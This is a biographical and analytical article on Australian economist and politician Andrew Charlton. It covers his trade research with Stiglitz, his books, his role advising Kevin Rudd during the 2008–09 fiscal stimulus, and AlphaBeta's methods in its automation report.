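# Andrew Charlton: economist, adviser to Kevin Rudd, founder of AlphaBeta and assistant minister

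## Economics training and books

Andrew Charlton, born in Sydney in 1978, is an Australian economist and a politician of the centre-left Labor Party. He trained at the universities of Sydney and Oxford and published his first book in 2005. From December 2007 to June 2010, through the global financial crisis, he was senior economic adviser to Prime Minister Kevin Rudd. After some years at the conglomerate Wesfarmers, he founded the consultancy AlphaBeta in 2015, and Accenture bought it in February 2020. He entered Parliament in May 2022 as the member for Parramatta, in western Sydney. Since May 2025 he has been Cabinet Secretary, a role in which he helps run cabinet business, and Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy, a junior post central to Australia's policy on artificial intelligence. He has written three books and two long essays.

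### Training and research

Charlton studied economics at the University of Sydney and graduated with the university medal. He then completed a master's degree and a doctorate at Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship. He taught at Oxford in his mid-twenties and then became a research economist at the London School of Economics. He also worked for the United Nations and the Boston Consulting Group, according to *Andrew Charlton*, the Wheeler Centre's speaker biography.

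Charlton also studied why companies set up abroad and what governments pay to attract them. In *Incentive Bidding for Mobile Investment*, a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, he found that competition between governments often does drive the size of the packages they offer investors. His most prominent journal article, *Intra-industry Foreign Direct Investment* (Alfaro and Charlton, 2009), appeared in the *American Economic Review* while he was working for Rudd. It used data on 650,000 subsidiaries of multinational companies to find out how many supply their own parent firm. Alfaro and Charlton combined input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other, with detailed industry codes, because broader codes would put a car maker and its gearbox plant in the same industry. They found that supplier subsidiaries were more common than economists had thought,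 even within rich countries, and that cheap labour or other cost differences did not readily explain where most subsidiaries were.

The rest of his academic work was on trade negotiations, and there he had a famous co-author.

### *Fair Trade for All* (2005)

In September 2003 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body in which governments negotiate trade rules, met in Cancún and failed to reach an agreement. They were two years into the Doha Round, a set of talks that was supposed to put poor countries first. The Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British colonies, then asked Joseph Stiglitz what a round that kept this promise would look like. Stiglitz had won the Nobel prize in economics in 2001 and had been chief economist of the World Bank. He and Charlton wrote the study, which they later expanded into the book. In the Carnegie Council's *Fair Trade for All*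 (2006), the transcript of a talk, Stiglitz described the work as a "blue-sky analysis" that began from what would help development most and left aside what politicians would accept. Several of the objections below are about whether that was a sensible starting point.

*A Development Round of Trade Negotiations?* (Stiglitz and Charlton, 2004) sets out developing countries' grievances about the Uruguay Round, the previous set of trade talks. After that round, OECD countries charged an average tariff on goods from developing countries four times as high as on goods from each other. Their support for their own producers, mainly farmers, came to more than $300 billion in 2002. Poor countries had signed binding commitments on intellectual property, customs and food safety in return for a non-binding promise of help with the cost.

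The standard advice to those countries in the 1990s was to cut tariffs quickly anyway. Suppose a tariff keeps open a shoe factory that cannot match foreign prices. According to the standard reasoning, removing the tariff closes the factory, its workers and capital move into something the country does better, and national income rises. Stiglitz and Charlton accept that this can happen, but dispute that it happens by itself in a poor country. In a passage that a blogger quoted in *Fair trade* (2007), they distinguish having low barriers from the process of lowering them, and point out that a shortage of labour is not usually what holds back new industries in developing countries. Many people there are already out of work, and closing the shoe factory may just add to their number.

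In his review *A case for tailoring*, the former US labour secretary Robert Reich (2006) listed what else was missing. Transport is too poor for people to reach the new jobs, training is scarce, few can borrow to start a business, and there is little or no public support to live on in the meantime. So the authors want countries to open their markets at the pace they build roads, schools and banks, with rich countries helping to pay.

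The European Union had opened its market to the least developed countries under a scheme called Everything But Arms, but Stiglitz told the Carnegie Council audience that trade in the newly opened areas hardly grew, because bad ports and roads cost exporters more than tariffs did. This evidence supports the claim that low tariffs alone achieve little, but it also weakens the case for the book's central remedy, more market access. Stiglitz accepted that greater access would have to come with aid.

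The remedy is a rule under which every WTO member would give free entry to all goods from every developing country that is both poorer and smaller than itself. "Smaller" means a lower gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, and "poorer" means a lower GDP per head. Salon's *Can we fix world trade?* (2006) credited the rule to Charlton in particular.

| Country | GDP | Population | GDP per head | Must open to | Gains free entry to |
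|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highland | $3,000 billion | 75 million | $40,000 | Midland, Lowland | none |
| Midland | $120 billion | 60 million | $2,000 | Lowland | Highland |
| Lowland | $8 billion | 20 million | $400 | none | Highland, Midland |

Highland is bigger and richer than the other two, so it must drop its tariffs on all their goods. Midland must do the same for Lowland but can go on taxing Highland's goods. Lowland doesn't have to drop any tariffs. If Lowland's GDP stayed the same but it had only 2 million people, its income per head would be $4,000, twice Midland's. Its economy would still be smaller than Midland's, but it would no longer be poorer, so neither would have to drop its tariffs for the other. Highland would still have to drop its tariffs for both.

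Stiglitz and Charlton (2007), in *The Progressive Tariff Reduction Scheme*, used Egypt as an example, with a GDP of $82 billion and $1,390 per head. Egypt would have to open its market to Uganda ($6.2 billion and $240) and to more than fifty other countries with a combined GDP of $500 billion. In return, it would get free access to more than twenty markets worth $28 trillion. The rule frees more trade overall if big countries tend to be rich. If the big countries were all poor and the small ones all rich, no country would be both bigger and richer than another, and the rule would have no effect. The correlation between size and income across WTO members was 0.6, so the rule would free a good deal of trade.

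The authors calculated that the median developing country would gain free access to markets 303 times the size of the economies it would have to open its own market to. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit, since it includes access that poor countries already had and compares whole economies. Measured by imports, the ratio is 113, still very lopsided, as the authors intended.

This rule is meant to improve on two simpler approaches. The first is reciprocity, the basis of WTO bargaining, in which each country cuts tariffs in exchange for cuts by others. That worked tolerably among rich countries, but Stiglitz and Charlton argue that it makes little sense to ask Saint Lucia to swap tariff cuts with the United States. They also reject giving the weakest countries the "Round for Free", an idea the EU's trade commissioner Pascal Lamy floated in 2004. Countries that contribute nothing have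 little say in the result, and an exemption leaves in place the barriers that poor countries put up against each other. Exporters in developing countries pay 70 per cent of their tariffs, or $57 billion a year, to other developing countries.

Rich countries already offered poor ones special tariff rates, but could withdraw them. In 1992 the United States removed $60 million worth of pharmaceutical imports from its scheme because it thought India's patent protection was too weak. A concession that can be withdrawn is a poor basis for building a factory, so the authors wanted a legal right instead. Their rule would also leave a poor country free to protect its industries against larger or more advanced economies. They are cautious about whether it should do so, and call the evidence ambiguous.

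Economists mostly agreed with the complaints about farm subsidies and clothing tariffs, but less so with the rule. In *A True Development Round?*, a review for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Lawrence (2007) pointed out that the rule contradicts the book's own argument that each poor country needs a policy fitted to its circumstances. Midland would have to admit all of Lowland's goods, whatever the state of Midland's banks and job market. Lawrence preferred a WTO in which members take on different commitments.

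He also thought the rule was likely to maximise trade diversion, in which a tariff exemption makes buyers switch from the cheapest producer to a more expensive one. Say Highland makes a shirt for $10, Lowland makes it for $11, and Midland charges a 20 per cent tariff. Midland's shoppers buy the Highland shirt for $12, of which $2 goes to their own treasury. Under the rule, the Lowland shirt is exempt and sells for $11. Shoppers switch and save $1, but the treasury loses $2, so Midland is $1 worse off on every shirt. Stiglitz and Charlton's partial answer is that rich countries would treat nearly all developing countries alike, so the poorest would no longer take business from the slightly less poor. That helps with imports into rich countries, where tariffs averaged 5.2 per cent, but does much less for imports into countries like Midland. Poor countries' tariffs averaged 14 per cent, and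 higher tariffs leave more room for diversion.

Outlook India's reviewer, in *Not Quite Correct, Jo*, accepted that rich countries should be more open to poor ones but could not see why the United States should open to China, which counted as poorer and smaller, and get nothing back. The same reviewer thought the rule would expose countries to their closest competitors. Reich asked how anyone would sell it to voters in rich countries who were already losing jobs and blaming globalisation. The authors reply that rich countries' tariffs are already low, so going to zero is a small step, and that safeguards against sudden import surges would remain. Their own earlier paper undercuts the claim about low tariffs, because it reports American tariffs of 15 to 35 per cent on more than half of imports in textiles and clothing, the industries that were losing jobs.

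Before Stiglitz and Charlton's book came out, the Yale trade economist T. N. Srinivasan attacked the papers behind it in *Doha Round of Multilateral Negotiations and Development* (2005). He found their idea of fairness between nations close to meaningless, arguing that fairness is owed to people and that countries sign trade agreements voluntarily. He also thought that special treatment had hurt poor countries in three ways: it let them keep their own costly barriers, let rich countries go on shutting out their crops and clothes, and left higher-than-average tariffs on the other goods they wanted to export. Stiglitz and Charlton make a quite similar argument against the "Round for Free". Their main disagreement with Srinivasan is over bargaining. He wanted developing countries to offer cuts to their own tariffs, while Stiglitz and Charlton thought that most of these countries had too little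 to offer. Later theory leaned towards Srinivasan's view on this point. Bagwell and Staiger (2012), in *Can the Doha Round be a Development Round?*, concluded that the round's two declared aims, much better market access and special treatment for developing countries, were incompatible.

Others thought the book too gloomy about trade. Douglas Irwin, in The New York Sun's *An Undeveloped Plan for the Developing World*, compared open economies with similar closed ones (Vietnam with Burma, Costa Rica with Honduras) and complained that the authors ignored what countries could gain by opening up on their own, without waiting for the WTO. He also found a serious omission in the book, which reports that Mexican wages fell in the decade after the North American Free Trade Agreement but does not mention the collapse of the peso in late 1994. McKinney, reviewing *Fair Trade for All*, wrote that it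 covers market failures at length but hardly mentions how governments fail when they try to correct them. The economist Huw Dixon was more favorable in Times Higher Education's *It's better all round if everyone opens up* (2007), praising the rule's clear, objective criteria and calling the book an excellent contribution.

WTO members never adopted the rule, and the Doha Round never reached its intended broad agreement. In a later report, discussed in the Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Right to Trade*, Stiglitz and Charlton instead proposed giving developing countries a "right to trade" under WTO law, enforceable through the WTO's disputes system.

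### *Ozonomics* (2007)

Charlton's second book, *Ozonomics*, was about Australia's economy. The country was deep into a long boom, and the conservative government of John Howard, with Peter Costello as treasurer, was about to fight an election on its economic record. Charlton argues that the two men did not do much to earn the boom. He gives much of the credit to the Labor governments of Bob Hawke and Paul Keating, which between 1983 and 1996 floated the dollar, struck a deal on wages with the unions and began exposing protected industries to competition.

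In most of the book, Charlton disputes six popular beliefs, which an anonymous economics blogger summarised in *Ozonomics by Andrew Charlton* (2007). He argues that budget deficits hardly raise interest rates, because the government's borrowing is small relative to the market for funds. He points out that Howard and Costello sold public assets to pay off Labor's A$96 billion of debt. He attributes low interest rates to low inflation and the central bank, and adds that households had borrowed so much that their total interest bill was higher than in the late 1980s. He thinks the government's workplace laws did little for employment and were aimed at the unions, calls its tax reform timid, and describes the housing boom as a swindle by the baby boomers on their children.

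The point about debt is valid but limited. A government that sells a company to repay a loan has less debt and fewer assets, and may be no richer. But the Howard government also ran budget surpluses, which asset sales do not explain.

Quiggin (2007), in *Ozonomics in Brisbane*, reported Stiglitz's endorsement that Charlton had made "a convincing case". Norton (2007), a commentator who shared Charlton's dislike of tariffs, was less impressed. He described the book as a cross between a textbook and a polemic, whose constant sniping would put off the conservative voters who most needed the economics. He also noted that the credit Charlton gave Hawke and Keating was not new, since Howard himself had praised their work on finance and tariffs, and that Charlton said little about what Labor would do next. The anonymous blogger objected that Charlton bases his case against "deregulatory overreach"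 on very few examples, chiefly the privatised employment service, and defends the conditions of people in work without asking how those conditions affect people looking for it.

None of this mattered much in the Labor Party. Rudd, then leader of the opposition, launched the book in Sydney in July 2007, and by December he was prime minister and Charlton was on his staff. Michael Cooney, who had advised two Labor leaders in those years, recalled the book in *The myth of the bad century* (Cooney, 2014) as "almost the only helpful book in eleven years of opposition".

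### *Man-Made World* (2011)

The two essays came out in *Quarterly Essay*, an Australian series that gives most of each issue to one long piece. *Man-Made World* starts from the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, where Charlton represented Rudd, and examines why governments cannot agree to cut emissions. His answer follows from *Fair Trade for All*. He argues that poor countries need much more energy to escape poverty, and that they will not give up growth to solve a problem that rich countries mostly caused. A plan that makes energy more expensive will therefore fail where emissions are growing fastest. Charlton puts his hopes in technology that makes clean energy cheap enough for poor countries to choose it voluntarily.

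An obvious objection to Charlton's argument is that cheap clean power does not close existing coal plants. The cost of solar electricity fell by more than four-fifths in the ten years after 2010, about as much as he could have hoped, but global emissions kept rising.

### *Dragon's Tail* (2014)

In *Dragon's Tail*, subtitled *The Lucky Country after the China Boom*, Charlton argues that Australia did too little with the wealth it gained from Chinese demand for iron ore and coal. In his account, Australians let the rest of the economy weaken, saved almost none of the windfall, and became dependent on one customer. He wants a more flexible economy, steadier public revenue, faster productivity growth, and more services sold to Asia.

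Cooney agreed with the warning but disputed the history. Charlton had written that Australia had "a poor twentieth century", and his chart of its rank among the world's richest countries had a long downward arrow drawn across it. Cooney pointed out that the same chart put Australia ninth in 1895 and eleventh in 1960, after a depression and two world wars, and that most of the fall came after that, to twenty-first by 1988. The trouble lasted one generation, under mostly conservative governments. Cooney thought this mattered because only a much longer decline would be an argument for dismantling the country's wage and welfare protections. He also objected to the word "we", because in his view the conservatives had spent the boom. From the other side of politics, a reviewer in The Spectator Australia noted that Charlton's figures for government spending stop in 2007, just before the deficits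 of the government he worked for.

Charlton's forecast that the China boom was ending looked excellent for about eighteen months, as iron ore fell from more than US$90 a tonne in mid-2014 to around US$40 at the end of 2015. But the price then recovered, passing US$200 in 2021, and windfall revenue from commodities helped bring the federal budget into surplus in 2022–23 for the first time in fifteen years. It was far too early to write of Australia "after the China boom". His warning about relying on one customer proved more accurate. From 2020 China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods in a political dispute, though it spared iron ore because it could not buy enough elsewhere. Australia got through the restrictions partly by finding other buyers and partly by luck.

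### *Australia's Pivot to India* (2023)

Charlton's latest book argues that Australia should build much closer economic and strategic ties with India, as a partner alongside China, both for the trade and to help balance power in the Indo-Pacific. He asks why two democracies with so much in common have had so little to do with each other, and sees Australians of Indian descent as the natural link between them. He launched the book with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in September 2023 in Parramatta. Charlton was by then the local member, and the electorate has a large Indian community.

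It is unclear how far India wants to open its markets. When the book appeared, Australia's trade with India was still a small fraction of its trade with China, and India has long been quick to protect its producers. In 2005 Srinivasan named it as the world's most frequent user of anti-dumping measures, the extra duties a government puts on imports it judges unfairly cheap. Charlton's 2005 rule would not help, because it would not require either country to open its markets to the other now that India has the larger economy and Australia the higher income per head.

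## Adviser to Kevin Rudd, 2007 to 2010

Charlton was 29 when Rudd became prime minister in December 2007 and hired him as senior economic adviser. This is a political post on the prime minister's personal staff, outside the public service. The adviser assesses the departments' advice for the prime minister, takes the prime minister's questions back to them, and negotiates with other ministers' offices. The adviser can't approve spending or give a department orders, and normally leaves when the prime minister does. Some biographies call Charlton "chief" adviser, and the Wheeler Centre gives 2008 as the year he started.

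Others held formal power over economic policy. Wayne Swan, the Treasurer, was the minister in charge of it and had his own staff. Ken Henry ran the Treasury, the department that advises the Treasurer. The big decisions during the financial crisis came from a cabinet committee of Rudd, Swan, the deputy prime minister Julia Gillard and the finance minister Lindsay Tanner. Charlton worked among these people. In *The Treasury and the Global Financial Crisis (A)*, 't Hart and Wanna (2011) report from interviews with Treasury officials that the department briefed Rudd almost every day from October 2008 to January 2009 and dealt constantly with his office and Swan's.

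A decade later, in *Fiscal policy in extraordinary times*, Charlton (2019) wrote about the fiscal stimulus of those years, the extra spending and tax cuts meant to keep up demand in the downturn. He reduced the problem to three practical questions: when to stimulate, what to stimulate, and how to withdraw the stimulus.

### When to stimulate

The standard objection to stimulus is that it comes too late. Australia publishes its GDP figures more than two months after the quarter ends, so a government trying to avoid a recession, usually defined as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, learns of the first fall when the second quarter is nearly over. It then has to design measures and pass them through Parliament. In the recession of the early 1990s, the first measures took effect two years after the economy began to slow sharply, and some of the money arrived during the recovery.

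Henry (2020), in *Fiscal response to the Global Financial Crisis of 2008-09*, recalled working in the Treasurer's office during that recession. The Treasury had advised against a stimulus, and the government had stopped listening to it. From 2004 his senior officials rehearsed for the next crisis, and he drew from this a rule of thumb that cash payments to households must total at least half a per cent of GDP and go out as soon as possible.

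The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and banks around the world stopped lending to each other. The cabinet committee met in Canberra on 11 October, with ministerial staff in the room. The Treasury recommended a package of at least half a per cent of GDP, and the ministers settled on nearly one per cent and announced it three days later. The government was acting on its fears about the economy, since the first official figure showing a fall in output did not come out until March 2009, almost five months after the announcement.

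That same weekend the government guaranteed bank deposits of up to A$1 million per customer, and offered to guarantee banks' other borrowing for a fee. Malcolm Turnbull, the leader of the opposition, had proposed a limit of A$100,000. According to 't Hart and Wanna, Rudd went much higher because he did not want to explain why anyone but the very rich should be left out. The guarantee calmed depositors but hurt lenders it did not cover. By the end of October several large mortgage funds had stopped investors from withdrawing their money. Two companies that financed car dealers' stock also pulled out of Australia, and the government set up a fund called OzCar to replace them.

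### What to spend on

| Package | Announced | Sum | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security Strategy | 14 October 2008 | A$10.4 billion | A$8.7 billion in cash for pensioners and low-income families, A$1.5 billion for first-home buyers, A$187 million for training |
| Nation Building Package | December 2008 | A$4.7 billion | Infrastructure, mainly colleges, universities and rail |
| Nation Building and Jobs Plan | 3 February 2009 | A$42 billion | A$14.7 billion for school buildings, A$12.2 billion in cash (up to A$950 a person), A$6.6 billion for social and defence housing, A$3.9 billion for energy efficiency, mainly home insulation, A$2.7 billion in business tax breaks |

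Construction spending puts more of each dollar into Australian jobs than cash payments do, but in October 2008 Henry could not find a significant public project that was ready to start. Tax cuts would also have been slow. Pensioners and families on benefits already received government payments, so the extra money reached them in December. Officials knew that some of it would go to dead people and to Australians living abroad, but accepted this in order to get the money out quickly.

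By February they had found projects to build. Schools stand on government land, so builders could skip most of the planning process, and the government used standard designs across 9,500 sites. 't Hart and Wanna's interviewees said Rudd also wanted something he could point to years later, since critics were calling the December cash a "sugar hit".

Cash can raise demand even if households save a good part of it. Barrett (2011), who had been Swan's chief of staff and so was defending his own side's work, used Treasury assumptions in *Australia and the Great Recession*. On those assumptions, a household that gets A$1,000 spends A$300 in the quarter when the money arrives and A$200 in each of the next two, and saves the other A$300. Imports make up 15 per cent of the spending, which leaves A$595 for Australian producers. At that rate, the A$8.7 billion of cash in October's package adds about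 A$5.2 billion to demand. A$1,000 of construction adds A$850, because only imports are deducted.

However, growth figures measure the change from one quarter to the next. The A$1,000 lifts output by A$255 in the first quarter but only A$170 in the second, so it *reduces* growth in the second quarter, and again when the spending stops. A single payment therefore raises growth at first but lowers it over the following year. The government avoided this by sending the next A$12.2 billion between April and June 2009, while the December money was running down, and construction spending then built up over the rest of the year.

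Barrett's 70 per cent is an assumption. In a study that Charlton cites, Andrew Leigh, an economist who became a Labor MP in 2010, used a survey that asked households what they had done with the 2009 payments. About 40 per cent of recipients said they had spent theirs, roughly twice the share in similar surveys about the American tax rebates of 2001 and 2008. The share of the money spent could be different, because a household that saved most of its payment may still have spent some. If it was also 40 per cent, A$1,000 would add only A$340 to demand.

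Retail sales suggest that people spent at least some of the money. Henry reports that retail trade rose 3.8 per cent in December 2008 and was still 4.5 per cent above its November level in March, while it fell by 2 to 3 per cent in the United States, Japan, Canada and Germany.

The home insulation scheme was the worst failure. Ministers chose it partly because it would employ people with few skills, and the industry assured them that workers needed only a one-day course before starting under supervision. Four installers died. The government closed the scheme in February 2010, and a royal commission concluded in 2014 that the government should have done more to protect inexperienced workers from dangerous work. The scheme was also a poor choice as stimulus because of its long delays, which Henry lists among its faults.

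### How to withdraw

Building projects are harder to stop early than cash payments, which end by themselves, and the government had planned to spend nearly two-fifths of the February plan's investment money after June 2010. By then the economy was growing, and the Reserve Bank, Australia's central bank, had been raising interest rates since October 2009. Government spending was still stimulating the economy while the bank was trying to slow it. Henry thinks the school programme lost some of its value because ending it early was politically too difficult.

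During the crisis, ministers used three sets of tables showing how each decision would affect the budget immediately, over several years and over forty years. This was sensible but hard to explain to voters. In *Contemporary challenges in fiscal policy*, an Australian Treasury speech given after the May 2009 budget, an official described presenting stimulus and budget repair together as "story-telling of extraordinary complexity".

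By mid-2012 the stimulus had ended, but the government was still running deficits. Between 2007 and 2012 the government went from A$24 billion in net assets to A$153 billion in net debt. Henry attributes about half of that change to the stimulus, which cost around A$90 billion before interest.

### Did it work?

Kennedy told a conference in June 2009, in *Australia's response to the global financial crisis*, that the Australian economy had grown by 0.4 per cent in the March quarter, on the first estimate, while every G7 economy had shrunk. Australian unemployment peaked below 6 per cent, while in the United States and Europe it had reached 9.5 per cent by July 2009. Henry had privately thought that anything under 7 per cent would be a very good result. More than 100,000 Australians still lost their jobs, and a reviewer for The Sydney Institute pointed out that output per person fell. Record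 immigration kept total output growing.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the stimulus. Henry repeats a Treasury estimate that without it GDP would have shrunk by about 1 per cent in 2008–09 and another 2 per cent in 2009–10. The second figure is out of date, as it fits the Treasury's May 2009 forecast that the economy would shrink by half a per cent in 2009–10 even with the stimulus. The economy actually grew by about 2 per cent that year, so subtracting the stimulus's estimated contribution of 1.5 points leaves a small rise.

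Barrett started with actual GDP, which fell by 0.9 per cent in the last quarter of 2008 and then rose by 0.9 and 0.4 per cent in the next two quarters. Subtracting the assumed effect of the stimulus gave him −1.2, +0.1 and −1.4 per cent. Because of the 0.1 per cent rise in the middle quarter, the economy without stimulus would have narrowly avoided a recession on the usual definition of two consecutive quarterly falls. It would still have been in a serious slump, with GDP in mid-2009 about 2.5 per cent lower than in September 2008.

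This method assumes how much each dollar of stimulus adds to output, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts the assumption. Barrett therefore also calculated how weak the stimulus would need to have been for it not to matter. The government put in A$40 billion over five quarters, and total output in that period was A$7 billion higher than if it had stayed at its September 2008 level. So if each dollar added more than about 18 cents, output would on average have been below that level without the stimulus. The OECD's estimates for Australia average about 70 cents, and the lowest IMF estimate for the G20 is about 40 cents.

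Some economists think the true figure could be close to zero. They argue that a government that borrows to spend pushes up interest rates, which draws in foreign money and raises the currency, so exporters lose what builders and shopkeepers gain. Tom Valentine, whom Charlton cites, called stimulus under a floating exchange rate "an accelerator tied to a brake". Anthony Makin argued from the national accounts that exports had saved Australia, helped by a cheaper dollar and Asian demand, and that federal investment had subtracted from spending in the two critical quarters. Barrett replied that the government had announced no substantial investment before February 2009, and that most of it then went through the states and would not appear in the federal figures.

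Henry responds to the exchange-rate argument by saying that the dollar and interest rates were both falling at the time and foreign lenders were scarce. That is convincing for the end of 2008. But he concedes that the dollar and interest rates might have fallen further without the stimulus. This matters more in Australia than elsewhere because the Reserve Bank, which cut its rate from 7.25 to 3 per cent, could have kept cutting, while the American and British central banks were already near zero. Without the stimulus, lower interest rates would probably have provided some of the same support to the economy.

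Henry calls the idea that China saved Australia a myth. Exports to China fell by almost a third between October and November 2008, and mining companies cut 15 per cent of their workforce in the six months to May 2009. But according to Barrett, exports to China had returned to their earlier level by February 2009, and Henry's figures show that total export volumes rose by 3 per cent in the first half of that year, although prices fell steeply. Chinese demand can't explain why Australian shops were busy at Christmas 2008, but it helped later in 2009. Without the stimulus, the first half of 2009 would very likely have been much worse. Nobody has shown convincingly how to divide the rest of the credit.

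### The G20 and Copenhagen

When a country spends on stimulus, some of the money goes on imports and boosts other countries' exports instead of its own economy. If all the large economies spend at once, each recovers some of that loss through its own exports. Rudd (2009), in *A strategy for sustainable economic recovery*, cited IMF research which found that coordination had made the stimulus 50 per cent more effective.

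Charlton was Australia's senior official for the summits where leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, tried to coordinate their response to the crisis. These officials, often called sherpas, negotiate most of the text before the leaders arrive. Australia mainly wanted the G20 to deal with the crisis because it is a member of the G20 but not of the smaller G7 or G8. 't Hart and Wanna credit Rudd with helping to win over President George W. Bush.

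The leaders first met in Washington in November 2008 and promised not to raise tariffs. In London the following April they agreed to find another US$500 billion for the IMF and to back a US$250 billion issue of its reserve assets. Rudd put their combined stimulus at US$5 trillion by the end of 2010, though this figure includes the increase in deficits that occurs in any recession. In Pittsburgh in September 2009, they named the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation, as Australia had wanted. They had less success with trade, the subject of Charlton's first book. In Washington they had promised to try to reach an outline deal in the Doha Round by the end of 2008, but they did not reach one.

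Charlton was also Rudd's representative at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the starting point of *Man-Made World*. Australia had offered to cut its emissions to 5 per cent below their 2000 level by 2020 whatever other countries did, and by up to 25 per cent as part of an ambitious global agreement. Rudd's position was weak because the Senate had rejected his emissions trading scheme at the start of the month. In the final hours of the conference, a small group of leaders put together an accord. They set a goal of keeping warming below two degrees and promised poor countries US$100 billion a year by 2020, but each country chose its own emissions target and none was binding. The full conference only "took note" of the accord. Rudd shelved the emissions scheme in April 2010, and Labor replaced him as leader in June. Charlton left with him and joined Wesfarmers.

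### What Charlton did himself

Charlton's posts are well documented, but his influence on particular decisions is not. Martin (2009), a journalist, called his role "hands-on" and reported that he was personally involved in every step of the crisis response, including the bank guarantees and OzCar, but did not report what Charlton advised. 't Hart and Wanna write that the ministers' "key advisers" were present at the October weekend but do not name them, and nobody has said publicly who argued for doubling the Treasury's minimum.

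Most of the detailed accounts come from the Treasury's side and credit the Treasury. Henry's advice to "go hard, go early, go households" became the slogan of the whole response, and one official told 't Hart and Wanna that the department had to turn Rudd into a Keynesian over the summer. Charlton may have been pressing the same case from inside Rudd's office, or he may have shared Rudd's worries about the deficit. His title alone is not enough reason to credit him with the school buildings or blame him for the insulation scheme.

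Charlton became briefly famous in June 2009, when he said that Turnbull had threatened and bullied him at a press gallery ball, warning him not to lie about whether Rudd's office had sought OzCar finance for a car dealer who was a friend of Rudd's. Turnbull's version, which Crikey quoted from a newspaper report, was that he had only given a younger man career advice, "always tell the truth", and that Charlton had brought up his own role. Godwin Grech, a Treasury official, admitted creating a fake email in Charlton's name that had seemed to prove the favour, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chronology of relevant events*.

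Cabinet records may eventually show more. The National Archives of Australia releases each year's papers after twenty years, on 1 January, so those for 2008 are due in 2029 and those for 2009 in 2030. The notebooks in which officials record what ministers say to each other stay closed for thirty years, so any notes of the October 2008 weekend are due in 2039.

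## Business career: Wesfarmers, AlphaBeta and Accenture

After Rudd lost office in 2010, Richard Goyder, the chief executive of Wesfarmers, hired both Charlton and Rudd's chief of staff, according to Inside Retail's *Rudd COS joins Coles*. Wesfarmers, a conglomerate with businesses from retail to mining, had bought the supermarket group Coles in 2007 for A$19.7 billion, which Just Food called the biggest takeover in Australia's corporate history.

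At Wesfarmers, Charlton spent two years in corporate strategy, working on acquisitions and other large projects, and two in operations, as a divisional finance chief and general manager, according to his speaker profile on Atlassian's events site. The division was Coles's liquor business, which was doing badly. Atkinson reported on the drinks trade site The Shout that Coles appointed him chief financial officer of liquor, also responsible for strategy and online sales. Inside Retail called him "head of liquor" from June 2013. Coles already had a liquor boss when it appointed him, so he probably started as finance chief and may have moved up later. He left Wesfarmers in 2014.

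### How AlphaBeta worked

Charlton founded AlphaBeta in 2015 with Fraser Thompson, who had a similar Oxford and Boston Consulting Group background and had then spent almost nine years at the consultancy McKinsey. Charlton ran the Australian business and Thompson ran the one in Singapore. Each man's publicity tends to call him the founder, as Eco-Business does for Charlton and Access Partnership's *Fraser Thompson* does for Thompson.

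Companies, governments and industry groups paid for AlphaBeta's work. *Australian strategy consulting firm AlphaBeta joins Accenture* (2020) lists a contribution to the Australian government's AI roadmap, an assessment of drone delivery, and an export plan for farmers in northern Australia. Google paid for at least two reports on the future of work. *AI and automation to drive massive skills shift* (Spatial Source, 2019) describes the later one, in which AlphaBeta projected that by 2040 Australians would spend 33 per cent more time in education and training.

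AlphaBeta's selling point was data on jobs, schools, housing and transport, as well as satellite data. In each of the two reports below, its analysts studied a large national question by measuring changes in very small units, such as work tasks or card payments, and adding them up.

### *The Automation Advantage* (2017)

AlphaBeta's *The Automation Advantage* (2017), the first of the Google reports, put Australia's gain from automation by 2030 at A$2.2 trillion. AlphaBeta looked at how machines would change the hours people spend on each task, while most press coverage at the time was about how many jobs machines would destroy. HuffPost ran an opinion piece calling the result an "antidote" to fears of mass unemployment.

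Nobody records how long Australians spend on each task, so AlphaBeta estimated it. The firm started with O*NET, a US government database that scores how often people in 964 occupations perform more than 2,000 activities. It converted the scores into how many times a week people do each activity and assumed that everyone works 40 hours a week. For each occupation, the number of times people do each activity, multiplied by the hours it takes and added up across all activities, must then equal 40.

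But there are more activities than occupations, so many answers fit. Suppose a shop assistant serves customers 20 times a week and counts stock five times. The total is 40 hours if serving takes an hour and a half each time and counting takes two hours, or if serving takes one hour and counting takes four. AlphaBeta's method favours the answer with the smallest sum of squared times, which here is about 1.9 hours for serving and 28 minutes for counting. Serving then fills almost 38 of the 40 hours, mainly because it happens more often. AlphaBeta narrowed the choice by assuming that similar occupations do a task at the same speed, but this still left more unknowns than equations.

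AlphaBeta then matched the American occupations to Australian ones and sorted the activities into six groups, three of which it counted as automatable: routine physical work, other physical work, and gathering and processing information. These took up 34 per cent of working time in 2015, and AlphaBeta expected 28 per cent in 2030, a fall of two hours a week. It attributed 71 per cent of the fall to people doing different things in the same job. It put the share at 40 per cent in 2000, but it had measured only 2006 to 2014 and extended the trend in both directions. Not every such fall is due to machines, since a factory that moves to China also reduces physical work in Australia.

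To put a value on the change, AlphaBeta compared two versions of 2030:

| A$ billion, 2015 prices | Everyone finds other work | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2015 | 1,637 | 1,637 |
| Growth of the labour force | +300 | +300 |
| Productivity growth from other causes | +450 | +450 |
| Time saved by automation | +160 | +160 |
| Hours of work lost | 0 | −160 |
| Change in the value of the work people do | +30 | −60 |
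| GDP in 2030 | 2,577 | 2,327 |

The difference between the best case and the worst is A$250 billion in 2030. AlphaBeta added up the differences for every year, discounted at 3 per cent a year, and got A$1.2 trillion. It expected the outcome to lie somewhere between the two cases. The gap is also larger than automation's own contribution. The first three rows of the table, which exclude automation, total A$2,387 billion. Automation adds A$190 billion to that in 2030 if everyone finds other work, and subtracts A$60 billion if nobody does.

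The other A$1 trillion would come from Australian companies catching up with American ones. AlphaBeta had no good international data on automation, so it counted a listed company as automating if its investment and its output per worker had both grown by at least 5 per cent between 2010 and 2015. Only 9.1 per cent of Australian companies met this test, compared with 20.3 per cent of American ones. A shipping company could pass by buying a bigger ship, without automating anything, and a company that automated heavily could fail. AlphaBeta cited Rio Tinto's 69 driverless trucks as a success, but Rio Tinto cut its investment steeply after 2012, as the boom that Charlton wrote about in *Dragon's Tail* faded.

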